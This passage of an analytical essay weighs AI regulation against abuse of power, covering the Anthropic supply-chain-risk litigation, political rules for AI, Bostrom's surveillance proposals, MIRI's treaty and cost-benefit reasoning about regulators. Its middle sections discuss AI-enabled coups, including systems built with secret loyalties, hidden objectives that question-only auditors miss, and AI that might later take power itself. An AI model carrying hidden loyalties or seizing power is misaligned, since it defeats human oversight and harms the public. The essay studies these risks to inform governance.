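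The government's evidence was also weak. Its only rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The memo relied on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but Anthropic showed that it had no such access. By the time of the ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models with hidden inner workings. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

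Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case, passed in 2018, refers to the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a product or deny its use. The majority held that the law does not require bad intent, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions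 and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's interpretation puts an open contract term in the same category as hidden sabotage. Under that interpretation, a company that sold the military a translation model but publicly refused to allow its use in interrogations might also count as a supply-chain risk.

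On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court announced its decision, so the designation was unlawful under one statute and valid under the other.

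The evidence of abuse is much stronger here than in the June case. Even if the D.C. Circuit is right about the 2018 law, that law does not explain the government-wide ban or the boycott. The government also had a narrower remedy, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Most of the harm probably would not have happened under a different defence secretary. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while the same restrictions were in force, which suggests that ordinary officials did not consider the restrictions a security threat. An official who disliked them could have bought another company's model. But if the appeals court's interpretation stands, future defence secretaries will find it easier to do what Hegseth did.

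### Political content in AI rules

Governments can also influence AI without singling out a company, by writing political requirements into general rules. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public. Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* applies to language models that federal agencies buy.

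| | China's measures | The American order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| Political requirement | Uphold "core socialist values" and produce nothing that incites subversion of state power or harms the national image | Be truthful and neutral, and do not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion |
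| How officials check | Security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion | Contract terms, with disclosure of documents such as a model's instructions or evaluations |
| Penalty | Warnings, orders to make corrections, suspension of the service | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

China's rules reach much further, because a company that rejects them cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public there. They also combine political control with ordinary safety rules. One article bans both promoting terrorism and inciting subversion, an offence for which China has imprisoned government critics.

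Under a technical document from February 2024, developers need two sets of at least 500 questions each to test their models. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The second contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on. A developer therefore has to make its chatbot give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss the subject.

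The American order leaves companies free to sell other models to the public or to give up federal business. The government also has a legitimate interest in buying accurate tools. But the order could affect the public if a developer finds a separate federal version too expensive to maintain. Its examples of dogma also come from only one side, which weakens it as a rule about neutrality.

An official who faithfully applied China's rules would still be censoring political speech, so replacing the officials who enforce them would make little difference. Because the rules authorise this harm, it is not strictly an abuse of power, and objecting to it requires a standard from outside the rules, such as a right to free expression. The American order leaves more to officials' judgement. One official might accept a developer's published instructions as proof of neutrality, while another, who already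 considered the company "woke", might cancel its contract over a few answers.

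## Could strong controls on AI lead to a lasting concentration of power?

Courts, voters and negotiators can still undo abuses such as the American orders against Anthropic in 2026. Some critics of strong AI controls fear that officials might gain powers that nobody could ever take back.

People who worry that strong controls on AI could lead to a lasting concentration of power argue that some dangers seem to require governments to monitor everyone, or to limit who may build AI. They say that powers created to address those dangers tend to outlast them, and that with advanced AI, the people who hold those powers may need far fewer others to carry out their orders. They conclude that misuse of the powers could become irreversible.

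The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each had a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all four were right would be about 24% (0.7^4). That leaves plenty of room for doubt, but a 24% chance would still be a serious risk if the concentration of power were permanent.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If one could have been made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, any science student could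 have destroyed a city.

Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

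Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom sees two general remedies if the hypothesis is true, one of which is extremely effective preventive policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

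Such a system would have to cover everyone, because only reducing the number of dangerous people would achieve little. Suppose 1,000 people would use a new weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 1,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent disaster only if the number needed was between 500 and 1,000, a probability of about 10% (log₁₀ 2 / 3). Bostrom likewise suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by 5% or 10%.

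The other remedy is global governance strong enough to restrain states. One of Bostrom's examples is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

He also describes how these remedies could go wrong. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

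Waiting for clear evidence of danger might not be safe, since the warning could come only hours or days before the harm. Bostrom therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use and showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

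### Does controlling AI require watching everyone?

Unlike the imaginary glass bomb, a frontier AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train, so a government can inspect data centres instead of people.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues relied on this fact in a treaty they drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

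Such limits soon go out of date. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take only 10^22 (3^4.2 ≈ 100) and could go unmonitored. Eventually, ordinary home computers could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. They propose instead to ban research that makes training more efficient, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

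In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that limiting who can obtain powerful AI would require "increasingly draconian measures". They expect AI to spread gradually through society, as electricity did. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, that costs are falling and that criminals can ignore licensing laws.

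Narayanan and Kapoor also think the restrictions would concentrate power. With fewer companies selling models, more products would depend on each one, and a single flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. This includes early warning systems, better defences against cyberattacks, legal protection for whistleblowers, openly released models, and several competing regulators instead of a single one. They concede that open models and competing regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control, and say governments should be ready to change course.

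MIRI's proposed research ban supports the prediction that limits on computing power would lead to further controls, but it does not show that resilience would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons may be far easier to use than to defend against, and that even if defenders eventually win, attackers may be able to do enormous damage first.

The disagreement is narrower on biological weapons. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own DNA-making machines. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of such orders. Either measure would control a narrow supply chain without monitoring everyone. The first step of the argument is therefore weak for dangers that can be controlled this way, and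 strongest for technology that anyone could use at home.

### Do powers outlast their purpose?

The historical record is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government tried to restrict encryption software by controlling exports and proposing a way for the government to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But terrorist attacks with dynamite led the FBI to expand its surveillance, and the country accepted the expansion.

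Encryption had powerful defenders because banks and online shops needed it. AI companies could also fight to end controls, but it may be harder to tell when the danger is over. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. If governments respond to each one by restricting who may build it, temporary powers could add up to a permanent expansion of control over what people may build, publish and research. Governments can also stop using a power without giving it up, as the US government did when it lifted its export order after 18 days.

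Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing board that a legislature created would do the first two, while an emergency decree requiring licences would do all three. The decree seems more likely to outlast its purpose, because no legislature would have voted on when it should end.

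### Governing with fewer willing people

Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on power.

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1% (0.8^20). If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33% (0.8^5). Real commanders would watch what the others did, so their decisions would not be independent, but a leader who needs fewer people still has fewer who might refuse.

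Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. In one, leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. For example, a head of state might demand that military robots work this way during a crisis, when there is little time for scrutiny.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including one that an army eventually bought. Whether testers detect such a loyalty depends on how much access they have to the system. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a team that could only question a model missed its hidden objective, while teams with access to its training data found it.

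Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the largest AI company will be able to perform around 10^23 operations a second by 2030. A human brain may perform the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 a second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system.

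All three depend on AI much more advanced than existed when they wrote in April 2025. Open and secret loyalties also depend on governments and armies putting AI in charge of important work, which legislatures still have time to influence. Generals also have good reasons not to buy weapons that obey one politician. Exclusive access is harder to prevent, because developers already use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

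### The trade-off between alignment and misuse

An AI system is aligned, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment makes the system less likely to seize power for itself, but can make it more useful to people who want to seize power. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities.

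An AGI that serves one group's goals may ignore the interests of everyone else. Developers could in principle avoid this by aligning it with the interests of everyone who matters morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that alignment does not by definition increase the danger of misuse. Whether it does in practice depends on the alignment methods.

They think many current methods probably do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The method works whether those preferences are good or bad, and a small amount of further training can undo a model's safeguards. Anyone with enough access can therefore change whom the model serves.

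The type of alignment matters too. A system that keeps its controller's original goals, even after the controller's goals change, is less useful for a long campaign of repression than one that keeps following new orders. But the first kind could drift out of human control as people's goals changed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making safeguards harder to break, developing methods to contain AI that may be untrustworthy and, especially, good governance.

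So whom an AI system should obey is a political question. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, which would restore part of the check that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse orders. But the law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis, and a leader could deceive the system about what was happening.

### Could misuse become permanent?

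Dictatorships have ended when generals changed sides, workers went on strike or successors quarrelled. Davidson and colleagues argue that a ruler with enough AI could replace striking workers and even the allies who helped the ruler take power in a coup. AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. If the ruler's country were also far ahead in AI, it might dominate the countries that could otherwise intervene.

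This is the least certain step, because no government has had such systems. If the coup affected only one country, others might still be strong enough to stop it. A ruler might also depend on AI systems with hidden goals, which could later take power themselves, ending the dictatorship without returning power to the public.

The risk of abuse also grows the longer controls last. Suppose a powerful control system has a 1% chance each year of falling into the hands of someone who would abuse it. The chance that this happens at least once is about 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99^20) and 39% over 50 years (1 − 0.99^50). The first takeover would mean some bad years even if voters and courts could remove the abuser, and it could be permanent if they could not.

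### What MIRI's treaty would control

The treaty could last for decades. The council governing it would start with the United States and China as members and could later admit other countries. The table shows the council's main powers and the limits on them.

| Power | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones | Smaller runs need no approval, and existing models stay in use |
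| Require groups of more than 16 advanced chips to be in monitored facilities | Smaller groups can stay outside them |
| Ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect | Exceptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars |
| Check researchers' work through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Checks should be as unintrusive as possible |
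| Punish or disrupt violators | Measures start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, but can escalate |

The limits on chips and training are precise, so an outsider could tell whether inspectors had exceeded them. But at the chip speed behind Epoch's estimate, 16 Nvidia H100 chips would perform 10^22 operations in about nine days and 10^24 in about two and a half years. Someone could therefore pass the lower limit outside a monitored facility, which gives inspectors a reason to seek wider powers.

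The limits on research are vaguer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so governments would not have to track the whole population. Even so, an official could use the interviews to harass a researcher who had criticised the government. The United States and China would each have strong reasons to catch the other training secret models, but much less reason to object if the other mistreated its own researchers.

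Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of the treaty for authoritarian ends. They suggest control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. They leave open exactly when the restrictions would end, but possible conditions include a long record of success in AI alignment and the creation of a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI.

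Halting development would also delay the third step of the argument, because officials would not gain AI systems that could replace most soldiers and civil servants, though they could still use existing models for surveillance. If a single global project replaced the treaty, its leaders could gain the exclusive access that the halt had prevented.

### A single national project

A national project would concentrate advanced AI much more directly, because it could bring most of a country's AI research and computing power under one authority. Davidson and colleagues note that a congressional commission has already called for an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the programme that built the first atomic bombs.

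Developing all advanced AI in a single project could reduce racing between companies, free up money for safety work and make models harder to steal. But nobody else would have comparable AI, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether the project's models were secretly loyal to particular people. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems. The government and army would depend on one supplier, and flaws in its AI could affect every system they used.

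Someone other than the president might seize power. In a fictional example by Davidson and colleagues, the head of a national project fears that the Pentagon will misuse its AI, so he makes the systems secretly loyal to himself. He later uses military robots to surround the White House.

They advise governments to avoid a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government creates one, they recommend several protections:

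- Several companies should be able to sell access to the project's AI.
- Courts and legislative committees should oversee it, ideally with allied countries.
- The legislature could approve the appointment and removal of its leaders.
- Formal rules should forbid the use of its AI for the political gain of a person or party.

They also recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, that no one person command enough military AI for a coup, and that security measures restrict even senior executives. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. A president could quickly cancel an internal rule, but would find it harder to dismiss a court or eliminate competing suppliers.

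### Does competition keep power dispersed?

Leaving AI companies alone could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues argue that, on the present course, a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, and that between one and ten people might control it.

Davidson and colleagues give economic reasons for expecting fewer leading developers. Frontier training is becoming more expensive, while serving another customer costs relatively little, so the industry has features of a natural monopoly. If AI can automate its own research, the first company to do so could pull far ahead, and a rival four months behind might then be several years behind in capability.

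They also acknowledge evidence against a lasting concentration of power. In one database, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than 20 have done so since. The computing power needed to match an older model also falls quickly, so latecomers can catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that licences and export controls may protect the leading companies from these competitors.

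Competition may keep power dispersed if rivals continue to catch up, but it could concentrate power if one company gains a lasting lead. That possibility is a good argument against having no controls, but it does not justify every form of control. Moving the leading systems from a company to a national project would leave just as few people in control of them, and those people would also have the state's police and army behind them. Requiring companies to share test results or give several auditors access would reduce the danger without transferring the systems to a new owner.

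### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have checked nuclear sites for decades without causing tyranny in the countries they visit. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent for their proposed treaty. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

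Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. That understates the importance of chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips are a less durable bottleneck than uranium, because better algorithms keep reducing the number a developer needs. No comparable trend has made it easy to build a bomb without uranium or plutonium.

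Inspecting AI chips would also intrude further into ordinary life than inspecting enriched uranium, which few businesses handle. Banks, hospitals and universities use AI chips for work they may want to keep private. Restrictions on research would also affect free speech. In the late 1970s, the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing secrets about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine eventually published them. Nuclear secrecy threatened press freedom, but the courts and the press remained independent.

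Chip inspectors would have no superintelligence, just as nuclear inspectors have no bombs of their own. This comparison is strongest for a treaty that limits inspectors to checking large groups of chips.

It is much less reassuring about a single national project, which would resemble the Manhattan Project more than an inspection agency. As Bostrom recounts, many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. Many later wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence over nuclear policy.

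## How can the harm an institution does be weighed against the harm it prevents?

Officials might abuse an AI licensing board's powers, yet the country could still be better off with the board than without it. Hospitals pose a similar problem. A study of more than 30,000 patient records in New York State found that medical care had injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays, and about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. Few people would close the hospitals, because many patients would do worse without treatment.

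In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), Wiener used this study to argue that regulation works like medicine ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment). Both can do harm even when they do more good, so the question is how to compare the harm with the good.

### Trading one risk for another

In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, Jonathan Wiener and John Graham argued that policymakers should weigh the danger a measure is meant to reduce, which they called the target risk, against the countervailing risks the measure creates. Car airbags are a standard example. By 1997, passenger airbags in the United States had saved 164 people but killed 32 children.

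The book divides these trade-offs into four classes, based on whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. Esty's 1996 review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, summarises them.

| Class | Type of risk | People at risk | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Hospitals trust the board's approval and stop testing models, so faulty ones still harm their patients |
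| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The board withdraws a model that leaks medical records, and the same patients wait longer for a diagnosis |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A developer moves trials of an unsafe medical model abroad, where other patients suffer the accidents |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A minister uses the board's power over unsafe medical models to silence a news chatbot |

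Risk transfer is a practical worry for AI. Carvão and colleagues warn that excessive regulation can drive companies to places with weaker rules, or lead them to design around the rules in ways that leave the risk in place but harder to see.

Graham and Wiener thought regulators were especially likely to overlook harm to people outside their area of responsibility, whom they called "omitted voices". This is a serious problem for AI oversight because abuse of power is often a risk transformation, in which reducing one risk creates a different risk for different people. For example, a board set up to protect patients might consult hospitals for months without speaking to journalists, even though its powers could be used against them.

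Wiener also distinguished countervailing risks from ordinary costs. Sealing a house against draughts, for example, may save its owner money but trap polluted air inside. A regulation's cost likewise doesn't determine how dangerous it is, so a calculation needs to include both its cost and its countervailing risks.

### The rule in symbols

Wiener suggested choosing the measure whose reduction in the target risk most exceeds its increase in countervailing risks. He rejected the advice to "do no harm", because it would rule out a measure that saved thousands of lives if it also caused one death. He also rejected the political scientist Charles Lindblom's suggestion that agencies could ignore important side effects and leave other agencies to deal with them.

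A later version, in Wiener (2014), in *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation*, also adds any side benefits and subtracts costs. For an AI oversight body, leaving out side benefits, the rule becomes:

N = B − (C + A + F) − K

N is the net benefit and B is the expected harm the body would prevent if it worked properly. C, A and F are the expected harms from regulatory capture, abuse of power and false assurance. Each is the probability of the problem multiplied by the harm it would do. K stands for the ordinary costs of regulation. (If an estimate of B already allows for capture, subtracting the same loss again under C would count it twice.)

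A positive N means the body is better than nothing, but it may still be a poor choice if another arrangement would have a higher N.

### How much risk of abuse is acceptable?

Suppose an AI disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to a country, and a licensing board would cut the chance of one over the next ten years from 2% to 1%. The board would prevent 10 units of harm on average (1,000 × 0.01). If its ordinary costs over the decade are 3 units, its net benefit is 7. These figures are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars or any other common measure.

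Now suppose that a serious abuse of the board's powers would cost 100 units and has a probability p. Leaving out capture and false assurance for the moment, the net benefit is:

N = 10 − 3 − 100p

This is zero when p is 7%, so the board is worth having only if the chance of abuse over the decade is below 7%, or about 0.7% a year.

Legislators don't have to agree on the exact chance of abuse to use this result. One who thinks it is 1% and another who thinks it is 5% can both vote for the board. Their disagreement matters only if their estimates are on opposite sides of 7%.

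The break-even point moves a lot when the other figures change.

| Change to the example | Benefit left before abuse | Cost of an abuse | Break-even chance of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| The board cuts the risk only to 1.5% | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Capture and false assurance cost 4 units on average | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| A disaster would cost 5,000 units | 47 | 100 | 47% |
| An abuse would cost 1,000 units | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

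A board that barely reduces risk but has powers it could abuse is likely to do more harm than good. If the board cut the risk only from 2% to 1.7%, it would save 3 units, just enough to cover its ordinary costs, and any chance of abuse would make it worse than having no board. People who expect AI to cause enormous disasters can reasonably tolerate a much higher risk of abuse than people who don't, even if both groups distrust officials equally.

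The answer can also change over time. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948. By then, according to Wiener, the vaccine was causing more illness than the nearly extinct virus. If developers learned to make AI much safer, a board that was once worthwhile could start to do more harm than it prevents, even if it did its job as well as before.

### Where the sum breaks down

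Nobody knows how likely a disaster is with or without the board. Even if the board cut the risk over a decade from 2% to 1%, a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence that it had helped, because the chance of such a decade would be 99% with the board and 98% without it.

This makes it easy for people to choose estimates that support the conclusion they want. Suppose the evidence is consistent with savings of 2 to 20 units and a 1% to 15% chance of abuse. A supporter who picks the most favourable figures gets a net benefit of 16 units (20 − 3 − 1), while an opponent who picks the least favourable gets a net loss of 16 (2 − 3 − 15).

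Wiener quotes the policy scholar Howard Margolis on a common double standard, in which analysts accept flimsy evidence of the risk a policy is meant to reduce but treat the policy's side effects as "only as serious as hard evidence can uncontrovertibly demonstrate". Opponents of regulation can do the reverse. In AI policy, both a catastrophe and a tyrannical regulator are largely speculative, so anyone who demands past examples of one should also demand them of the other.

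A legislature weighs these harms when it decides whether to create the board, even if it never calculates them. Esty argued that fear and lobbying are more likely to drive the decision when nobody analyses the risks openly. But he also described a Republican plan from the 1990s that would have required an analysis covering 23 criteria for any rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. He thought its purpose was to obstruct the environmental regulator. A rough calculation that shows which guesses affect the result is more useful than a demand for precision that nobody can achieve.

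Harms also fall on different people. The New York study found that medical injuries were more common among uninsured patients and at hospitals in poor minority neighbourhoods, even after allowing for other factors. A simple total would hide this. If abuse of the licensing board mainly harmed people with little political influence, a legislature might count their losses double. The 100 units would become 200 and the break-even chance of abuse would fall to 3.5%. But no calculation can show that double is the right weight, and the people who choose the weight are unlikely to be the ones at risk.

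Even harms of the same size may not be equally bad. Wiener cites research in which people said they would prefer a fatal accident to fatal cancer by a factor of about two. There is no obvious way to weigh a wrong diagnosis against a censored news story.

Some harms cannot be undone. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommends adjusting most regulation as experience accumulates, but recognises that nobody can learn from a disaster that ends civilisation. He thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for such risks. However, the precautions could also create catastrophic risks, such as a government that nobody can remove.

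Suppose an abuse would be permanent and do 5,000 units of harm instead of 100. The break-even chance of abuse falls from 7% to 0.14%. But if the AI disaster would also be permanent and do 100,000 units of harm, the board prevents 1,000 units, and the break-even chance rises to about 20% (997 / 5,000). We can therefore use irreversibility as an argument for or against the board only after considering it for both the abuse and the disaster.

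Finally, some people believe that certain rights should never be weighed against the harm that violating them would prevent. They would object to a law that let the board censor political criticism even if the censorship prevented more harm than it caused. A legislature can respect this view by refusing to grant that power, then use the calculation to choose among the remaining designs.

The same absolute rule is harder to apply to a mere risk that an official will violate someone's rights. Any police force or court creates such a risk, and so would any AI regulator. Wiener cites the legal scholar Christopher Schroeder, who took seriously the idea that people have rights against being put at risk but concluded that justice does not require zero harm to others. Someone who believes in absolute rights can therefore forbid a board from censoring critics and, without contradiction, accept a small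 chance that a dishonest official will try to do so.

### What is the alternative?

The value of B depends on what would happen without the board. Economists have long disagreed about how to make this comparison. In the mid-twentieth century, many studied market failures, such as pollution that harms people other than the polluter, and recommended government action to correct them.

In *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"*, the RAND economist Charles Wolf (1978) argued that a market failure is a necessary but not sufficient reason for government to intervene, because policymakers also have to compare the market's actual faults with the likely faults of the remedy. Wolf defined nonmarket organisations as those that get their money from taxes, donations or other sources besides sales, so his theory covers a non-profit AI evaluator funded by donations as well as a government agency.

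Wolf identified four kinds of nonmarket failure. "Internalities" are an organisation's private goals, which may replace its public purpose, as when a licensing board rewards examiners for clearing applications quickly. Redundant and rising costs could arise when two agencies repeat the same tests. Derived externalities are unplanned side effects, such as developers moving abroad. Distributional inequity includes an unfair distribution of power, which could let the board's chair favour some companies over others.

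James Buchanan took a similar view. He was a founder of public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests as other people do. In a 1979 article quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2017), he said the field offered a theory of government failure "fully comparable" to the theory of market failure. He expected that comparing markets and governments "warts and all" would leave government with a smaller role than economists had favoured around 1950 or 1960 (Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

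But Buchanan, in *Market Failure and Political Failure*, later called his comparison confusing because it suggested that the same kind of test could identify failure in both markets and politics. Economists judge markets by how efficiently they use resources, but efficiency is a poor test of whether a licensing board treated a government critic fairly. This is one reason the two kinds of failure are hard to measure in the same units.

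In a 1969 passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Harold Demsetz criticised the "nirvana approach", which compares an imperfect existing institution with an ideal. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another instead. He thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies: that an untried alternative must be better, that it will be free, and that people can be changed to suit it.

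Supporters of an AI licensing board make all three mistakes if they assume that it will work better than the present system, cost almost nothing and employ only selfless experts. Opponents can make the same mistakes about life without a board if they assume that competition will reward safe developers, that lawsuits are cheap, and that executives will put safety ahead of beating their rivals. Without AI rules, companies, courts and insurers make the decisions that a regulator would otherwise make, and that arrangement is imperfect too.

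Demsetz did not always follow his own advice. Cole (2013) points out in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that, two years before giving it, Demsetz had argued that private property was better than shared ownership. He examined the cost of improving the shared system but did not try to estimate the cost of switching to private property. Cole prefers the approach of the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote that we choose between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

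Dickinson uses Demsetz's argument to oppose new AI laws, and adds that agencies cannot pursue every violation, so officials have to choose whom to punish. He quotes Justice Robert Jackson's warning that a prosecutor may "pick people he thinks he should get" and then look for an offence. This is a real danger with a licensing board, but also with prosecutors using the ordinary fraud laws that Dickinson would rely on instead. The danger counts against a new AI law only to the extent that the law gives officials more opportunities to punish selectively.

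The courts also have limits. Richard Epstein, whose work Dickinson draws on, proposed letting many more landowners sue the government. According to Cole, the legal scholar Neil Komesar objected that this would require a judiciary so large that it would change the character of the courts. Someone who wants judges to handle most harm from AI should likewise estimate how many cases they could hear and how long victims would wait.

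Dickinson's main example is California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it quickly to avoid a stricter ballot measure, and industry lobbyists helped weaken it. He concludes that the choice in such cases is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". Yet he also says the Act meaningfully expanded users' rights. If so, the weakened law may still have been better than no law, which is the comparison Demsetz asked for.

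### Who should carry the burden of proof?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. If that burden falls on supporters of a licensing board, the board isn't created, but if it falls on developers, they aren't allowed to release their models.

The case for putting the burden on supporters starts with how little legislators know. Dickinson borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can collect the scattered knowledge people have about their own circumstances and preferences. He notes that after at least a century of interest, researchers still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people. Legislators can hardly expect to know more about the effects of generative AI. A mistaken law may also prevent the experiments that would have exposed the mistake. This argument is persuasive for harms that are limited,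 easy to notice and possible to compensate, such as when a shopping chatbot misstates a price.

The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they create the risk, profit from it and hold most of the evidence. If the public had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could benefit from not looking for dangers. Waiting for proof would be worst when the harm could be catastrophic, because the proof might be the catastrophe itself. Strong versions of the precautionary principle use this reasoning to put the burden on whoever creates a potential risk.

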